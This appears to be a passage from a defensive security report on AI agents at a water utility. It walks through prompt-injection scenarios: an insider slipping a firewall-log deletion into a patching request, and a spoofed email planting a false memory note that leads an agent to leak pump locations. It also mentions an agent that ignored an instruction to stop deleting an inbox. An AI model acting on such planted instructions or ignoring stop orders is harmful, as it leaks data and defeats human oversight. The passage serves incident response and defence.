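The logs will contain private emails and perhaps gate codes, so only a few people should be able to read them. If the utility uses AI to sort its alerts, that AI will also read whatever an attacker wrote in an email, so it should not be able to dismiss an alert or delete a record.

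### The update agent that deleted the firewall logs

In a scenario from the Australian-led guidance, a patching agent with write access across the file system deletes the firewall logs because a dishonest employee added that instruction to a legitimate request. A filter might well classify the combined request as routine maintenance.

As described earlier, checking the employee's own permissions would have stopped the deletion. If that check fails, what investigators can learn depends on logging. When the agent runs under a shared administrator account and the only copy of the firewall's logs is on the firewall itself, investigators find a gap in the records that an administrator seems to have caused, and they may never learn what the insider was hiding.

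If the firewall had also sent its records to a separate server, the deletion would have removed only the local copy. The agent's log would show that the employee had asked for the deletion. Investigators could then start with the period the employee wanted to erase.

The agent did not need such broad access, because installing patches requires permission to change program files but not to delete security records. The guidance's rule of holding every deletion request for human review would give the organisation another chance to stop the deletion, provided the reviewer noticed the request at the end of the sentence.

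### An incident at the utility, hour by hour

Suppose a stranger emails the maintenance department on Monday, posing as a contractor's new site manager. The agent saves the address to its memory as a genuine contact, because the utility does not yet require staff to confirm notes the agent takes from outside email. Over the next three days, the agent sends the stranger two emails with the locations and repair dates of six pumps. The supervisor approves both. The agent also opens nine work orders at the stranger's request.

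At 09:00 on Thursday, the real contractor phones about something else and mentions that it has no new site manager.

| Time | What staff do | Ordinary or new |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | The control room checks the dosing pumps using separate sensors. IT pauses the agent and everything in its queue | Ordinary, except for the queue of agent actions |
| 09:15 | IT disables the agent's account, cancels its tokens and replaces its keys | Ordinary |
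| 09:30 | IT preserves the paused machine, logs and emails, along with the agent's memory, instructions and model version | Machine, logs and emails: ordinary. The rest: new |
| 10:30 | IT traces every run that used the false note, and every system or person that received the results | Checking connected systems: ordinary. Tracing the influence of a note: new |
| 13:00 | Staff cancel the nine orders, recall any mechanics and check the work already done | Ordinary |
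| 16:00 | Managers finish notifying the authorities, the contractor, and the agent and model suppliers | Ordinary, except for the model supplier |
| Friday | IT restores the version from before Monday and tests it before returning any permissions | Restoring a backup: ordinary. Checking memory and repeating trials: new |

IT should pause the agent's virtual machine instead of switching it off, because switching it off could erase the text the agent was working on. Telling the agent to stop is not enough. When one researcher told an agent to stop deleting their inbox, it kept going. IT should block the agent's actions at the gateway, where the agent cannot override the block.

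Some services keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, because they check only its signature and expiry time. This is another reason to use short-lived tokens and to keep the gateway closed until the last one has expired.

The false note makes the investigation harder than for an ordinary break-in, because IT must look for decisions the note influenced as well as machines the attacker reached. Those decisions include work orders that contain no suspicious words. If the vendor's assistant has read those orders, IT must also check what the assistant did. The earlier list of which agents can influence each other shows where to start.

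To find the cause, staff can repeat Monday's task in the sandbox, using the saved text, memory and model version. If the agent sends pump details to the stranger in 14 of 50 runs with the false note and in none of 50 without it, that is strong evidence that the note was responsible, even though most runs ended harmlessly. The test is much less informative if the supplier no longer offers that version of the model, so IT should ask the supplier to keep it available.

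Staff can cancel an order or return a spare part, but they cannot recall the two emails. They should assume the stranger still has the pumps' locations, inspect those sites and change any access codes the emails contained. Managers should also check notification deadlines within the first hour, because some may run from when the utility discovered the problem.

Restoring last week's version removes the false note, but the model is just as likely to act on the next one. Before restarting the agent, the utility should require staff to confirm notes taken from outside email, and it should change the approval prompt to show when an address is new. The agent can then run with read-only access for a week while staff check its proposals.

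The guidance recommends investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to the STPA method described earlier. Investigators using CAST would ask why approval seemed reasonable to the supervisor at the time. If the approval prompt showed a familiar company name but hid the unfamiliar address, blaming the supervisor would leave the prompt unfixed, and it could mislead the next approver.

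The same response works if no attacker was involved, though staff would have less reason to suspect stolen keys. The utility should rehearse the response at least once a year and time how long it takes to pause the agent. If only one person knows how to pause it, the rehearsal should take place while that person is away, to test whether other staff can do it.

### Patching software and containing models

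Suppose the investigation also finds a fault in the gateway's software that let the agent skip a check. The utility follows a familiar process and reports it to the maker, which writes a patch that removes the fault once installed. The fault receives a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and other customers can search their inventories for the affected version.

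The model's tendency to trust input from unknown sources has no equivalent patch, and a list of affected versions might include every version. More training or a filter may make such attacks succeed less often, and the utility can limit the damage, but none of these measures lets anyone mark the weakness as fixed.

Vulnerability programmes can handle prompt injection when it exposes a flaw in a particular product. Microsoft, for example, treated EchoLeak as a flaw in Copilot and fixed it, although Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it different severity ratings. The vulnerability record covers one route by which Copilot could leak data, and closing that route did not stop language models from following instructions in emails.

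General attack methods belong in catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, which help with threat modelling but do not show which product a customer should update. They leave a gap for weaknesses such as an agent obeying 2 per cent of malicious emails, so the utility should keep its own list of these, with the measured rate, the date of the last test and the control that limits the damage. Each entry stays open until the agent no longer needs the dangerous access, since removing that need may be the closest equivalent to a patch.

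### Twice as many recorded flaws

The conventional part of this work, handling known vulnerabilities, is growing quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, or about 316 a day. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in vulnerability records to AI-assisted searching. That is plausible, but according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, part of the growth came from allowing more organisations to issue identifiers.

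VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of these flaws, a share that has stayed steady as the total number of flaws has grown. For flaws found by AI, the share was about 1 per cent in July, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

A steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent would imply about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November. The difference in periods is far too small to explain that gap, so the two companies are probably counting different things. The trend within each count is more useful than a comparison between them.

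Google's researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. A patch shows which part of a program its maker changed, and therefore where the old version is weak. Once a fix is published, attackers may learn how to exploit the flaw before customers install the fix.

Severity scores alone are a poor guide to what to patch first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much the business depends on it. At the utility, a moderate flaw in the tool gateway may need patching before a severe one in a disconnected test computer. The UK's NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. IT could start preparing by checking how many updates its staff can test and install in a week.

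### AI-assisted attacks and good practice

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) described a rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, originally built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

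Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found "nearly everything" it had seen was preventable with good security practice. None of the weaknesses was new. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, so they could find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect.

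This is encouraging for a utility with limited money, because the same patches, passwords and network limits protect it from both human and AI attackers. But the NCSC could only assess attacks that someone had noticed, and quiet attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed. The finding is also about attackers who use AI, mostly against ordinary weaknesses. It does not show that good practice would stop nearly all attacks on the utility's own agent, which is exposed to prompt injection even on a fully patched machine.

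The finding may also soon be out of date. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers who can find unknown flaws depend less on victims having neglected basic security.

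The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. The utility can probably do both for its office network and tool gateway. It cannot safely patch a chlorine controller that quickly, because an untested update could stop the dosing. Removing unnecessary connections is therefore more urgent at the treatment plant, and engineers can test the patches while the controllers are out of an attacker's reach.
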